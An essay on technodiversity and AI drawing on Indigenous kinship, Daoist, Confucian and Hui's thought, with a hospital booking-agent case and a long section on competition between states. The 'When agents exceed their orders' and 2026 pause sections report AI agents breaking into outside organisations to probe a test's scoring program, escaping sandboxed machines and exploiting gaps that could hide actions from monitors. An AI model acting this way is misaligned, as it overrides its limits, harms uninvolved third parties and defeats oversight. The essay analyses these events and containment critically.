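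Suzanne Kite, a Lakota artist, adds that kinship carries obligations. Someone who wants to become a relative through the Lakota ceremony has to provide a feast and should be ready to give away everything they own. Computers are made of mined stone, so a person who enters into a relation with AI also enters into one with the mines. In her view, people therefore owe something back to everyone and everything a system draws on. A community makes its decisions by its own protocols, its established ways of dealing with others. A position paper on Indigenous protocol and AI, which Lewis edited in 2020 after workshops in Honolulu, similarly recommends that developers work with particular communities and extend their ethics to the raw materials.

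The strongest objections in the essay come from its writers' friends. Archer Pechawis, a Plains Cree artist, raised the idea of accepting AI as kin at a dinner party of mostly Native guests, and most of them opposed it, some vehemently. One wrote to him afterwards that AI had already arrived as an exploitative, capitalist technology. Keith Goulet, a Cree language keeper, was willing to accept an AI as kin but added a proviso, explaining that he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his grandchild. Pechawis worries less about a rogue AI than about anonymous ones that work for governments and companies and share their values. He would like Cree people to create their own programming languages, but Indigenous people make up about 5 per cent of Canada's population and could produce only a tiny fraction of the world's AI.

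Kinship doesn't require trust. Some northern hunting peoples call the bear "grandfather", but they keep their distance from it and sometimes kill it, with ceremony. Treating an AI as kin would likewise be compatible with confining it if it is dangerous. Deloria's covenant is harder to apply to AI, because it needs a partner that can accept or reject terms, and a developer can train a language model to agree to almost anything.

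Lou Manuel Arsenault, a Mexican-Canadian writer, applies Hui's method to the Aztecs in *Of Enemies and Venison* (2026), though he said in Blue Labyrinths' interview *The Question Concerning Technology Is Political* (2026) that he hesitated to follow Hui's Heideggerian approach. His main concept is identification. Aztec warriors identified with the captives they took for sacrifice, hunters with their prey, and mothers with their children. The Florentine Codex, a sixteenth-century record of Aztec life, reports that a captor called his captive his beloved son and wouldn't eat the captive's flesh at the feast, because he would be eating himself.

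Arsenault doesn't want to bring back sacrifice. He wants people to recognise themselves in whoever is at the other end of a technology and to refuse "othering technologies", by which he seems to mean those that turn people and other beings into things. A political community with real autonomy would decide which technologies to accept. The interview isn't about AI, but he connected these ideas to AI in a talk at ICI Berlin called "From Intelligence to Dominance".

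Identification did little to help the Aztec captive, since his captor's fatherly feelings didn't stop the priests from sacrificing him. Similarly, a clerk's sympathy for the patients she turns away doesn't get them an appointment. Arsenault's demand that the community decide is therefore more useful than identification alone, because a community can forbid something.

Penny Yiou Peng spoke after him in Berlin. Impulse Magazine's *Penny Yiou Peng* describes her as a writer and art critic with roots in Beijing whose work engages Daoist cosmology, technology and ritual. Her title, "Artificial Wisdom? Insights from Chinese Thought", replaces the expected "intelligence" with "wisdom". It gives no rule of conduct, but the *Laozi* suggests a possible one in its remark that whoever knows when to stop meets no danger. On this reading, which goes beyond Peng's title, wisdom would lie in knowing what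 is enough. People would owe an AI system a purpose that has an end and would not ask it for more. Those who live with the results would decide when to stop.

### An agent that books appointments

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to book outpatient appointments. The agent predicts which patients won't turn up and sometimes gives two of them the same slot. If each has a 40 per cent chance of staying away, a single booking would leave the slot empty 40 per cent of the time. Double-booking cuts that to 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4), but 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6) both patients come and one has to wait. The patients predicted most likely to miss appointments tend to be those with shift work, small children or a long bus journey, so the agent makes life harder for people who already find it hard to attend.

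None of the authors above discusses such a case, so the table applies their principles to it.

| Approach | Purpose | Pace | Refusal | Who may switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Fill every slot | As fast as the software allows | The agent declines what its developer has ruled out | Managers and the supplier |
| Daoist | Enough appointments, with slack in the day | Some slots stay empty | Staff may leave the agent unused | Whoever finds it does more harm than good |
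| Confucian | Help staff and families to do their duty | The agent stops where a person ought to speak to the patient | It won't cancel an operation or send bad news by itself | The senior nurse or doctor whose role it is |
| Kinship | The health of patients, staff and the places the system draws on | Time to consult before each change | A community may withdraw its records | The hospital and the communities it serves, by an agreed protocol |
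| Arsenault | Treat patients as people like the staff | As long as the community needs to decide | No scores that mark out unreliable patients | An assembly of patients and staff |

A simple calculation supports the Daoist row, even though it may look the least practical. In the simplest mathematical model of a walk-in clinic, patients arrive at random and consultations vary in length. The average wait is the average consultation time multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the day the doctor is busy. With ten-minute consultations, patients wait 40 minutes on average if the doctor is busy 80 per cent of the time, and more than three hours at 95 per cent. Slack therefore helps patients, and it would also help a manager who cared only about the figures, just as any manager would like Pao Ding's knife. But once the software has worked out the most profitable amount of slack, that manager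 will stop there, even if the doctor still has no time to listen.

In the Confucian version, a nurse instead uses the agent's 40 per cent prediction as a reason to pay attention to the patient. She telephones, learns that the patient can't get a babysitter on Tuesdays, and moves the appointment. Arsenault's assembly might forbid the score altogether, and the nurse would then have to ring everyone or nobody. The four models conflict, so a hospital couldn't simply adopt them all.

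Many of the safeguards are the same in every row. The agent should see only the records it needs. The hospital should log what the agent does, test changes on past data before they affect patients, and check whether some groups wait longer than others. Someone on duty must also be able to stop the agent at any hour, even when no assembly is sitting and no elder is available. Under any of the four models, a hospital would therefore have to separate the emergency stop from the decision to have such an agent, which can be made slowly and collectively.

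The emergency stop also depends on staff being able to work without the agent, which engineers can't build into it. If nobody in the hospital remembers how to book appointments by hand, switching the agent off closes the clinic, so the person on duty will hesitate. Vallor and Wong wanted people to keep practising care for moral reasons, but practice also makes it easier to stop the agent. Staff who still do some of the booking themselves can keep the clinic open without it, so in this respect non-mastery strengthens oversight.

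### A constitution with reasons

Among the large AI companies, Anthropic has come closest to writing some of this down. Its 2022 method, Constitutional AI, used a list of principles. The constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026 is far longer and explains to the model the reasons for what the company wants. A few prohibitions are absolute, such as the one against helping anyone build weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Otherwise Anthropic prefers to cultivate judgment, partly because a model that rigidly follows a rule, such as always recommending professional help, might learn to see itself as the kind of entity that protects itself before it helps anyone.

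For now, Anthropic also asks Claude to give a very high priority to not undermining human oversight, above its wider ethical judgment. Claude may disagree, and may decline to take part in something it finds wrong, as a conscientious objector does, but it may not deceive its overseers, sabotage its work, try to escape or resist a shutdown. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without anyone noticing, including the model.

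Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Claude has any moral status, and it has taken some inexpensive precautions in case it does. In August 2025 it let some models end conversations with persistently abusive users. In November 2025 it promised to keep the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them.

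Anthropic's treatment of Claude partly fits the four models. The company accepts that it owes Claude reasons and some consideration, and Confucians would recognise the attempt to form a character for a role. Its promise not to delete a model limits what the company may do, and Claude's ability to end a conversation limits what a user may do. But Anthropic wrote the constitution, interprets it and can revise it. It also trains Claude on the text, and concedes that Claude's endorsement is therefore weak evidence that the text is right. The arrangement is not a covenant in Deloria's sense, because one party drafted the terms and shaped the other's consent. The communities that supply text, labour or minerals also have no say in the terms.

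The purpose hasn't changed much either. Claude is a commercial product, and Anthropic wants it to be very useful to paying customers. Anthropic writes in the constitution that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. This is an unusual admission for a company, and it amounts to saying that the pace and purpose are wrong but that somebody else sets them.

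On balance, this is a gentler form of mastery, with a few real limits on the master. This is only partly a criticism, because requiring Claude to accept correction also protects third parties, and control for protection is not the same as mastery. If Anthropic let a model with unverified values veto its own retraining, it would expose people to a risk they never agreed to. Giving Claude reasons doesn't settle whether the relationship is one of mastery, because reasons can be given out of respect or to improve compliance, and Anthropic seems to have both motives.

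### When agents exceed their orders

Critics of non-mastery can point to what AI agents did in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the test's scoring program worked. The same month, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests since April, and that one model's malicious software had run on 15 systems. In September, OpenAI paused much of its work with its most capable models after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. Reuters then reported that the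 company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These events make it hard to recommend any attitude as a substitute for containment. Nobody at Hugging Face or the other organisations had agreed to be part of a test. Giving a model reasons as well as rules didn't prevent the breaches at Anthropic, though the tests were misconfigured, and nobody knows how a model trained on rules alone would have behaved. A defender of non-mastery might say that developers who train agents to maximise scores shouldn't be surprised when the agents target the scoring system. That may be a fair diagnosis, but engineers still have to contain the agents that already exist.

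Three of the four models allow for confining an AI. An AI treated as a relative can still be dangerous, one given a role has limits, and a community that may refuse a technology may also confine it. Jacobs's choice not to control would not allow confinement if it means leaving a running agent alone. But the tools in his village lie idle, and an agent that nobody starts can't break into anything. If the choice means not starting a dangerous agent, the Daoist advice would be stricter than most safety policies. OpenAI's pause looks similar, although the company means to resume once it is confident in its additional safeguards.

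Shutting down an AI raises few difficulties, because a person can honour it as a relative or a colleague without keeping it at work. Anthropic's promise to preserve its models also makes retirement less final. But thieves could steal a stored copy of a dangerous model, so the company has to guard it for as long as the copy exists.

The real conflict is over testing. Testers often put a model in a staged situation without telling it, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. But people who have made a covenant with a relative can't routinely deceive it, and Confucians count trustworthiness among the chief virtues. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that it has to weigh honesty towards Claude against the need to test it in artificial scenarios. A reasonable compromise would be to tell a model that tests will happen but not when, as hospitals do with fire drills,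 though hospital staff have agreed to the drills. Testing could then continue, whereas rejecting even that much concealment would make strangers bear the risk of an untested agent.

Bing Song of the Berggruen Institute writes in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that aspects of Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism help explain why some Chinese philosophers are less alarmed about AI than their Western counterparts. People who are less alarmed can still be careful, and being less alarmed may help them think clearly, but it does not show that AI is less risky.

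Non-mastery can help to prevent such incidents early on, when people ask whether they need an agent at all, what it may access and whether they could do without it tomorrow. A good safety engineer asks the last two questions anyway, but her employer seldom pays her to ask the first. Non-mastery helps much less later on. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Nobody had been giving the agents the kind of attention that Pao Ding gives a difficult joint. But no person could have read 70,000 messages and files as they arrived, so that attention would have required another program to watch the agents and someone ready to cut them off.

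## Does competition push every society towards the same AI?

A hospital that does without an AI agent may leave more appointments unfilled, but a state that adopts less powerful technology than its rivals may lose trade, influence or even its independence. An AI developer in the same position may lose its customers and investors. This competitive pressure is probably the most serious threat to technodiversity, because it could remove the differences between societies even if everybody wanted to keep them.

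Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI, has described how competition could have this effect. Historians and philosophers had long argued about whether technology determines how societies develop. Those who doubted it pointed to cases such as the early bicycle, whose shape depended for years on what young racers, women in long skirts and nervous older riders each wanted. Dafoe thinks both sides can be right at different scales. People within one country choose among technologies for many reasons over a few years, but military and economic competition limits which of those choices last across many countries over centuries. He calls this military-economic adaptationism.

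Competition between societies resembles natural selection. Societies adopt different technologies, and some of these bring more wealth or better weapons than others. Societies with these advantages can conquer the rest, dictate terms to them or outbid them. Weaker societies then either copy the stronger ones or lose the freedom to decide for themselves. This can happen without anyone intending it or seeing the world as standing-reserve. For example, a people that reveres its river may still dam it if a neighbour's dams are powering arms factories.

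This argument is harder for Hui to answer than the one about the turbine because it accepts his premises. Even if different cosmologies lead people to build different things, competition between societies would eliminate any cosmotechnics that did not make its owners strong. Hui's theory could then be right about the past but unworkable as a programme.

The argument is easy to confuse with the belief that technology has a will of its own. In *Neosubstantivism as Cosmotechnics*, Vaccari (2020) attacks the Silicon Valley version of that belief. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, describes the world's machines as an organism that follows the same principles as living things, and the engineer Ray Kurzweil presents the merging of humans and machines as the destiny of the universe. Vaccari calls this picture a self-fulfilling prophecy. He also thinks it is itself a cosmotechnics, because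 it tells people what the cosmos is like and that they should wait hopefully while a few entrepreneurs do the work.

Dafoe's argument mostly escapes this criticism, since Dafoe traces the pressure to rivalry between people. But Vaccari's remark about prophecy still applies to part of it. A government that is sure its rivals will race has a reason to race, and its rivals will then cite its racing as their own reason. Some of the pressure therefore comes from what people expect of one another, and it would weaken if they had grounds to expect something else.

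Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that leaders do more to speed up the adoption of technology when competition among states is intense, because they fear attack or coercion. But *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* shows that competition doesn't affect all societies equally. Gunpowder came from China, and armies all over Eurasia used it expertly, yet by the 1700s Europeans were far ahead. Competition can't explain this by itself, since other rulers had rivals too. The paper explains the gap with a model in which war is a tournament and armies improve a weapon by using it. Rulers develop the weapon only if their political incentives and the kind of war they fight make it worthwhile. Competition thus pushes some societies much harder than others, and those it pushes early gain experience that latecomers can't simply buy.

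### Steamships in China and Japan

Hui acknowledges that the West's technological advancement allowed it to defeat the Japanese, the Chinese and other Asian civilisations. He quotes Kant's remark of 1795 that China and Japan had "wisely" limited their contact with foreigners, and comments that Kant wrote too early to see what would happen.

The First Opium War began in 1839 after Chinese officials destroyed British merchants' opium. Britain's fleet included the *Nemesis*, an iron steamer that drew so little water that it could go up rivers and attack forts from behind. Chinese war junks could do little against it. In 1842 China ceded Hong Kong and opened five ports to British trade. In the Second Opium War, British and French troops reached Beijing and burned the emperor's Summer Palace. Japan faced similar pressure in July 1853, when the American commodore Matthew Perry sailed into the bay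 of Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships, two of them steamers, and demanded that Japan open its ports. When he returned with a larger squadron the following year, the Japanese government signed a treaty.

China and Japan came under similar pressure within a few years of each other, but they responded at very different speeds. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, attribute the difference to each country's earlier position. China had dominated its region for centuries, so its officials were slow to believe that anything was wrong with institutions that had always worked. Many thought China had lost the wars because it held back. The central government collected about 30 million taels of silver in 1800 and hardly more in 1890, and the court did not allow railways until 1889. It attempted thorough reform only after the disasters of 1895 and 1900, and the dynasty fell in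 1911.

Japan's leaders already thought of their country as weak. British ships bombarded Kagoshima in 1863, and a year later a Western fleet put the guns at Shimonoseki out of action. Satsuma and Chōshū, the domains attacked, supplied most of the men who overthrew the shogunate in 1868. That year the new government had the emperor announce that "knowledge shall be sought throughout the world" to strengthen his rule. Within about five years it had abolished the feudal domains, introduced conscription and begun taxing land uniformly. In 1905 Japan defeated Russia.

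This explanation competes with Hui's, which blames a formula of essence and use that Japan's reformers also shared. But Haym and Motin compare only two cases, and they identify entrenched institutions partly by the resistance that entrenchment is supposed to explain. Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng also argue that geopolitics played a decisive part in the divergence of China and Japan. None of these explanations gives cosmology much of a role. Selection could explain why both countries had to change, even if it can't explain why one changed sooner.

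Japan is the more worrying case for a defender of technodiversity, because its modernization succeeded. In 1887 the statesman Inoue Kaoru said that Japan had to make its empire "like the countries of Europe" and its people like the peoples of Europe. The Japanese kept their language, their emperor and much else, and they adapted what they borrowed to local conditions. But the easiest things to keep were those that didn't leave them vulnerable to foreign gunboats. They also acquired an empire by the same means that had threatened them. Hui wants non-European cultures to take over modern technology within their own frameworks "without falling back into war and fascism". Japan took over the technology within its own framework, but it did not avoid either.

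One detail of Japan's reforms suggests that several designs can survive competition if they work about equally well. The new government modelled its army on the French and its navy on the British, because there was no single best practice to copy. But Prussia had beaten France in 1871, and in the 1880s Japan's army switched to the German model.

### How fast a gap opens

Differences in growth matter so much because they compound. In a simple model, two societies start with economies of the same size. One adopts whatever raises output fastest and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other keeps some technologies out and grows by 6 per cent. After t years, the faster-growing economy is (1.10/1.06)^t times as large as the other. It is 2.1 times as large after 20 years, when it produces 68 per cent of their combined output, and four times as large after about 37 years.

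The slower society has not failed by its own standards. After 37 years its economy is more than eight times as large as it was at the start, and its people may be quite content, but it is weaker than its neighbour. If AI raises the faster society's growth to 30 per cent, the gap becomes fourfold in about 7 years, less time than many governments take to plan and build a railway. No large economy has ever grown at that rate for long, so the figure illustrates what some people expect from AI and is not a forecast.

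The model's result depends on the assumptions that a larger economy can coerce a smaller one, that the slower society can't borrow the faster one's methods, and that the slower society gains no advantage from being different.

The Opium Wars count against the assumption about coercion, at least in its simple form, since China had the larger economy and lost. Britain could turn its resources into force on the other side of the world, while the Qing court could hardly raise its own taxes. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) cites a definition of military effectiveness as the process by which armed forces convert resources into fighting power. Societies differ greatly in how well they do this. A larger economy also doesn't always try to coerce. The United States has an economy more than ten times the size of Canada's, and Canada has remained independent. Nuclear weapons can protect a poor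 state from a rich one. The slower societies might also form an alliance, and if their rival's economy were four times the size of each of theirs, four of them together would match it.

Even so, AI may make coercion easier, since agents can attack remotely, as they did when they broke into Hugging Face. Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer have the deepest military effects, because they change the whole economy that supports an army. If AI is one of these technologies, a society can't easily confine it to one area of life, as it might a particular weapon. But armies and industries took decades to reorganise around electricity, so a lead in AI may also take longer to become a military lead than the model suggests.

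Borrowing technology makes a large difference at ordinary rates of growth but much less at the AI rate. Milner and Solstad point out that states overwhelmingly rely on technology invented abroad, so a model without borrowing is unrealistic. Suppose the slower society grows by 6 per cent before any borrowing, and copies enough each year to close a fixed share of the gap, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two economies.

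| Growth of the faster society | Share of the gap removed each year | Ratio after 20 years | When the ratio reaches 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 2.1 | After about 37 years |
| 10% | 5% | 1.6 | Never (it levels off near 2.1) |
| 30% | None | 59 | After about 7 years |
| 30% | 5% | 14 | After about 8 years |
| 30% | 15% | 3.7 | Never (it levels off near 3.9) |

A society that closes 5 per cent of the gap each year would need more than 13 years to halve it, even if the leader stood still. That is fast enough to coexist with a neighbour growing at 10 per cent a year. If the neighbour grows at 30 per cent, borrowing at this rate delays a fourfold gap by only one year, and the society would have to borrow about three times as fast to stay below it. The case for technodiversity therefore depends heavily on how much AI speeds up growth, which nobody knows.

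A society that copies everything stays independent but loses what made it different. It might instead copy only what it needs for defence. In *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, Hariri and Wingender find that in every region except Western Europe, most countries are closer to the technological frontier in arms than in economic development. So a country can arm itself without becoming like the country it buys from. But they also observe that rulers outside Western Europe could use modern arms to entrench themselves over societies that had modernised very little. A government that imported advanced AI only for its army and police, and left its farmers and schools to their own ways, could preserve local traditions but leave nobody free to criticise them.

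The third assumption is wrong, since shared crops and shared algorithms can fail everywhere at once, but correcting it doesn't help the slower society much. To cancel the advantage of growing 10 per cent a year instead of 6, a disaster would have to destroy about 31 per cent of the faster society's output every ten years, and the slower society would have to escape it. The maize blight of 1970 destroyed 15 per cent of one crop in one country. If the faster society grew 30 per cent a year, the disaster would have to destroy 87 per cent of its output each decade. Someone who expects AI to cause catastrophes on that scale has a strong argument for keeping AI out of some societies, but that argument depends on catastrophe, not on the ordinary benefits of variety.

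If one society keeps an old way of farming alive and the rest of the world later needs it, everyone benefits, but only that society has grown more slowly to preserve it. Selection works on each society separately, so a society gains no competitive advantage from what it contributes to the others.

### Guns, telephones and clones

People who think societies can resist this pressure usually cite societies that rejected a powerful technology. The most famous example is Japan's supposed abandonment of firearms. Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese, who had used guns in huge numbers in the wars of the sixteenth century, went back to the sword and did almost entirely without guns for more than 200 years.

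Japanese historians have rejected this account. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) collects their evidence, much of it from surveys that local lords made at the time. Villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and warriors had 200. The 1588 decree ordering peasants to hand over their weapons mentioned firearms, but officials mainly enforced it against people who carried swords, because swords distinguished warriors from everybody else.

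Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, explains that for much of the period people regarded these village guns as farm tools for scaring off or killing the boar and deer that ate the crops, and villagers did not turn them on one another. Guns clearly became weapons again only in the 1840s, when villagers grew anxious about masterless samurai and other disorderly people.

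Japanese gun production did change, though not in the way Perrin described. In 1607 the shogunate, the Tokugawa military government, made Nagahama the only authorised centre of gun-making. It paid the gunsmiths there a stipend whether or not they produced anything, so that they wouldn't sell to others. Output fell steeply, and gun design hardly advanced. Many historians think this was because peace made guns less important. Alexander Astroth maintains that the shogunate deliberately put an end to innovation, and the pseudonymous blogger lupusyonderboy (2021) quotes him with approval in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*.

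On either view, the restraint depended on having no rivals. The Tokugawa had beaten the other lords, kept their wives and heirs in Edo as hostages, and restricted foreign trade so tightly that no domestic enemy could easily get weapons from abroad. For two centuries nobody could take advantage of Japan's old-fashioned muskets. When Perry arrived, the country rearmed within a generation. The case therefore supports Dafoe's view more than Hui's.

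The Old Order Amish, a Christian community in North America, provide a better example of selecting technology by a moral standard. They ask whether a device would weaken the family or the community. Each church district, usually a few dozen families, follows a set of mostly unwritten rules called the *Ordnung*, which its members review before communion twice a year. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, the church banned telephones from homes in the early twentieth century but later accepted a shared telephone in a shed at the end of a lane, where people can call a vet but are unlikely to chat for long. Many farmers are allowed to power machinery at the barn with a tractor engine but must work the fields with horses, because a man with a tractor could farm far more land than his neighbours and would need less of their help.

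Amish practice fits Hui's definition of cosmotechnics well, because the Amish understand their separation from the world as a religious duty and express it in how they plough and use the telephone. Which societies selection favours evidently depends on what is measured, and by population the Amish have done well. They grew from about 5,000 in 1900 to around 400,000 now, because their families are large and most of the children stay.

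But the Amish, who are pacifists, don't have to defend themselves. The army that protects them uses every technology it can get. The government has allowed them to refuse military service, and in 1972 the Supreme Court let their children leave school after the eighth grade. Their way of life depends on the tolerance of a powerful state that has shown little restraint with technology itself. The same state was much less tolerant of the continent's Indigenous peoples, who also had their own technics.

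Nearly the whole world has held back from cloning humans. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries banned reproductive cloning. In 2018 scientists in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned by the same general method as Dolly, which made a human clone look more feasible, yet nobody is known to have produced one. Cloning people offered no military or economic advantage. A cloned soldier would take about eighteen years to grow up, like any other. The method also fails often and can harm the child and the woman carrying it. Opinion divided over the uses of cloning that did promise a benefit. Britain banned the birth of cloned babies in 2001 but allowed scientists to clone embryos for stem cell research.

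In all these cases, the people who held back could bear the consequences, somebody could enforce the decision, and a breach was hard to hide. Frontier AI (the most capable systems at any time) fits the first condition poorly, and it is uncertain whether it meets the other two.

| Case | Why holding back was affordable | Who enforced it | What would reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokugawa limits on gun-making | No rival at home or abroad could exploit it | The shogunate | Workshops and sales outside the authorised centres |
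| Amish choice of devices | The United States provides defence | The church district | Neighbours see a tractor in the field |
| Ban on cloned babies | Clones bring no advantage | Courts and medical regulators | A child |
| Pauses in frontier AI | Only if they are short, or if rivals pause too | Mostly the developer itself | Little that outsiders can see without access |

Of the three cases, only cloning involved many independent, competing states, and it required no sacrifice from any of them. This seriously weakens the historical case that technodiversity could survive. The table doesn't prove that restraint in AI is impossible, but it suggests where to look for change, such as ways to make a rival's restraint visible. It also suggests that communities could refuse AI in schools or farming long before a state could refuse it in defence, if the state leaves them alone.

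### The pledge and the pauses of 2026

AI developers gave evidence for both sides in 2026. The clearest support for the selection argument came in February, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

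Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, thus concluded that it shouldn't stop alone. It can reasonably argue that a pause helps nobody if less careful rivals take its place. Selection works this way, since each developer's reason to continue is that the others will. Under the condition that a company must have a significant lead before it pauses, a company six months ahead can stop for only part of that time before its lead is no longer significant. If several companies are close together, none of them meets the condition.

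OpenAI's conduct seems to point the other way. After the attack on Hugging Face, it announced in August that it had halted some of its training for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources towards safety. The September pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra followed. No law required any of this, and a firm worried only about falling behind would presumably have made its repairs and kept training.

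However, the September pause lasted only 11 days. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Even a society growing by 30 per cent a year would lose less than 1 per cent of its output if it stopped growing for 11 days. Such a short pause is hardly a competitive disadvantage, so it is weak evidence of whether a developer could bear a long one. The shelved release is better evidence, because a company gives up revenue when it holds back a finished product. But customers wouldn't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI may have been protecting its reputation as well as the public.

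This suggests that competition doesn't always reward the developer who takes the fewest precautions. Dafoe's argument can accommodate this point, but people who cite him often miss it. Airlines compete fiercely, yet an airline often loses customers after a crash. A developer whose agents break into other companies faces lawsuits, investigations and worried customers, so rivalry may push all developers towards better containment. This pressure applies mainly to harms that people notice and can trace to the developer, and would be much weaker for harm that spreads slowly or falls on people who aren't customers.

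OpenAI's work during the pause was also about containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how it cut its training environments off from the internet and then had its strongest models try to break out of them. These agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses and found no easy route to the internet that agents could have used while hiding from its monitors.

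The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) carries a Reuters report that METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during an outside pilot review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

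OpenAI's reason for pausing matters as much to Hui's question as the length of the pause. The company stopped because it had temporarily lost control of its agents, and it resumed once it believed it had regained control. A developer could do this many times without ever considering a different kind of AI. The pauses show that a leading company can slow down for safety, at least briefly, which matters to the people its agents might harm. But slowing a technology down does not produce an alternative to it. When OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, it used reinforcement learning again, now in environments without internet access.

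## What politics could keep different technologies alive?

If Chinese companies overtook their American rivals for good, a hospital in Nairobi might buy its booking agent from Hangzhou instead of San Francisco, but the agent would still double-book patients it predicted would miss their appointments. Hui made the general point in his 2017 essay on cosmopolitics, which called for a politics that would be more than the old geopolitics with China or Russia in the leading role. *For a Philosophy of Technology in China* (Lovink, 2017) quotes his observation that "China is on the same technological time-axis as the West", which explains why a new leading country would change so little.

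Competition between states wears down the technological differences Hui wants to preserve, so he needed a political theory to go with his theory of technics. He offers one in *Machine and Sovereignty* (Hui, 2024), the last volume of the series that began with *Recursivity and Contingency*. He wrote much of it during the pandemic, when he had just moved from Europe to a restless Hong Kong and governments were tightening their borders. He recalls in the preface that reading Hegel and Carl Schmitt there made their abstract concepts uncomfortably concrete.

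### From Hegel's state to Schmitt's blocs

Hui rejects the view that politics and technology are two spheres, one of which reacts to the other. In *An Introduction to Machine and Sovereignty* (Hui, 2025), he borrows the idea of the megamachine from American historian Lewis Mumford. The first megamachines were societies such as ancient Egypt, where kings, priests, scribes and masses of labourers worked together like the parts of one device. Hui looks for a political epistemology behind each megamachine, meaning a model of knowledge that people carry over from science into the organisation of society. In the seventeenth century the model was the mechanism, and Thomas Hobbes compared the state to an automaton with springs and wheels. Towards 1800 the organism replaced the mechanism as the model.

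Hui wants planetary thinking to come next. Its three tasks are to get beyond nation-states locked in economic and military competition, to find a language in which different peoples and species can coexist, and to respond to the ecological crisis in terms other than territory. He distinguishes it from planetarization, the process by which Western technology spread everywhere and put the whole world on one timetable. He noticed the timetable when it failed and a postcard he sent from Berlin to Japan in the summer of 2021 took more than two months, longer than the writer Mori Ōgai's letters to Tokyo had taken over a century earlier.

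People who want to re-engineer the planet's climate or leave for Mars are not thinking planetarily in Hui's sense, because they treat the Earth as an artefact, much as the power company in Heidegger's example treated the Rhine. A world with two or more leading powers would not be planetary in this sense either, because it would only change who controls more resources and markets.

Hui is interested in Hegel because Hegel saw the state as an organism. In the *Philosophy of Right*, families, trades and officials sustain one another as organs do, and people become free as members of the whole. Hui finds two limits in this view. The organism ends at the state's border, and Hegel sees only friends and enemies beyond it. Cybernetics has also produced machines that correct themselves as organisms do, so being organic no longer distinguishes a state from a machine.

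In *Technology and the Task of Planetary Thought*, de Boer (2025) writes that Hui concludes that today's states no longer govern and have become passive recipients of global technology and climate change. This seems to conflict with Hui's introduction, where he insists that the state never withered away and recalls an argument that national governments ultimately saved the banks after the financial crisis. Perhaps he means that states are strong enough to act but all act in the same direction. For example, a government that spends billions to win the AI race is hardly passive, even though it didn't choose to be in a race.

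Schmitt, a jurist who served the Third Reich, defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, the moment when normal rules no longer apply. Hui calls this political vitalism, because the decision gives the state a soul that procedures cannot supply. Its appeal to him is understandable, since a government that shuts down a working camera network does something the system's own logic would never lead to. But such a decision can end a technology without putting another in its place, and Schmitt's use of the idea helped to justify a dictatorship.

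Schmitt thought the nation-state was in decline and proposed the *Großraum* ("large space"), a bloc of territory big enough to resist American universalism. He took the word from industry, where engineers and companies at the turn of the twentieth century had joined small local areas into one large economy by linking their energy and electricity supplies. The term therefore began with much the same kind of network as the one that made the Rhine a source of power on demand. Hui shares Schmitt's wish for plurality but thinks the bloc only extends the state. He also notes that Aleksandr Dugin has built it into the Eurasian project that others have used to justify the invasion of Ukraine.

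Hui's objection applies to AI. American and Chinese blocs could each have their own chips, clouds and models and exclude the other's. People inside each bloc would still live with one kind of system, and because the blocs would be arming against each other, they would probably copy whatever worked.

### Diplomacy about knowledge

Hui instead proposes an epistemological diplomacy. In an earlier e-flux essay, *For a Planetary Thinking*, he wrote that existing diplomacy helps states to conquer markets through "soft power" once they can no longer conquer land. The new diplomacy would focus on knowledge and set up programmes to protect biodiversity, noodiversity and technodiversity together. Hui does not specify its budget, headquarters or membership. One could imagine Māori and Sámi broadcasters teaching each other to build speech recognisers while each keeps its own recordings.

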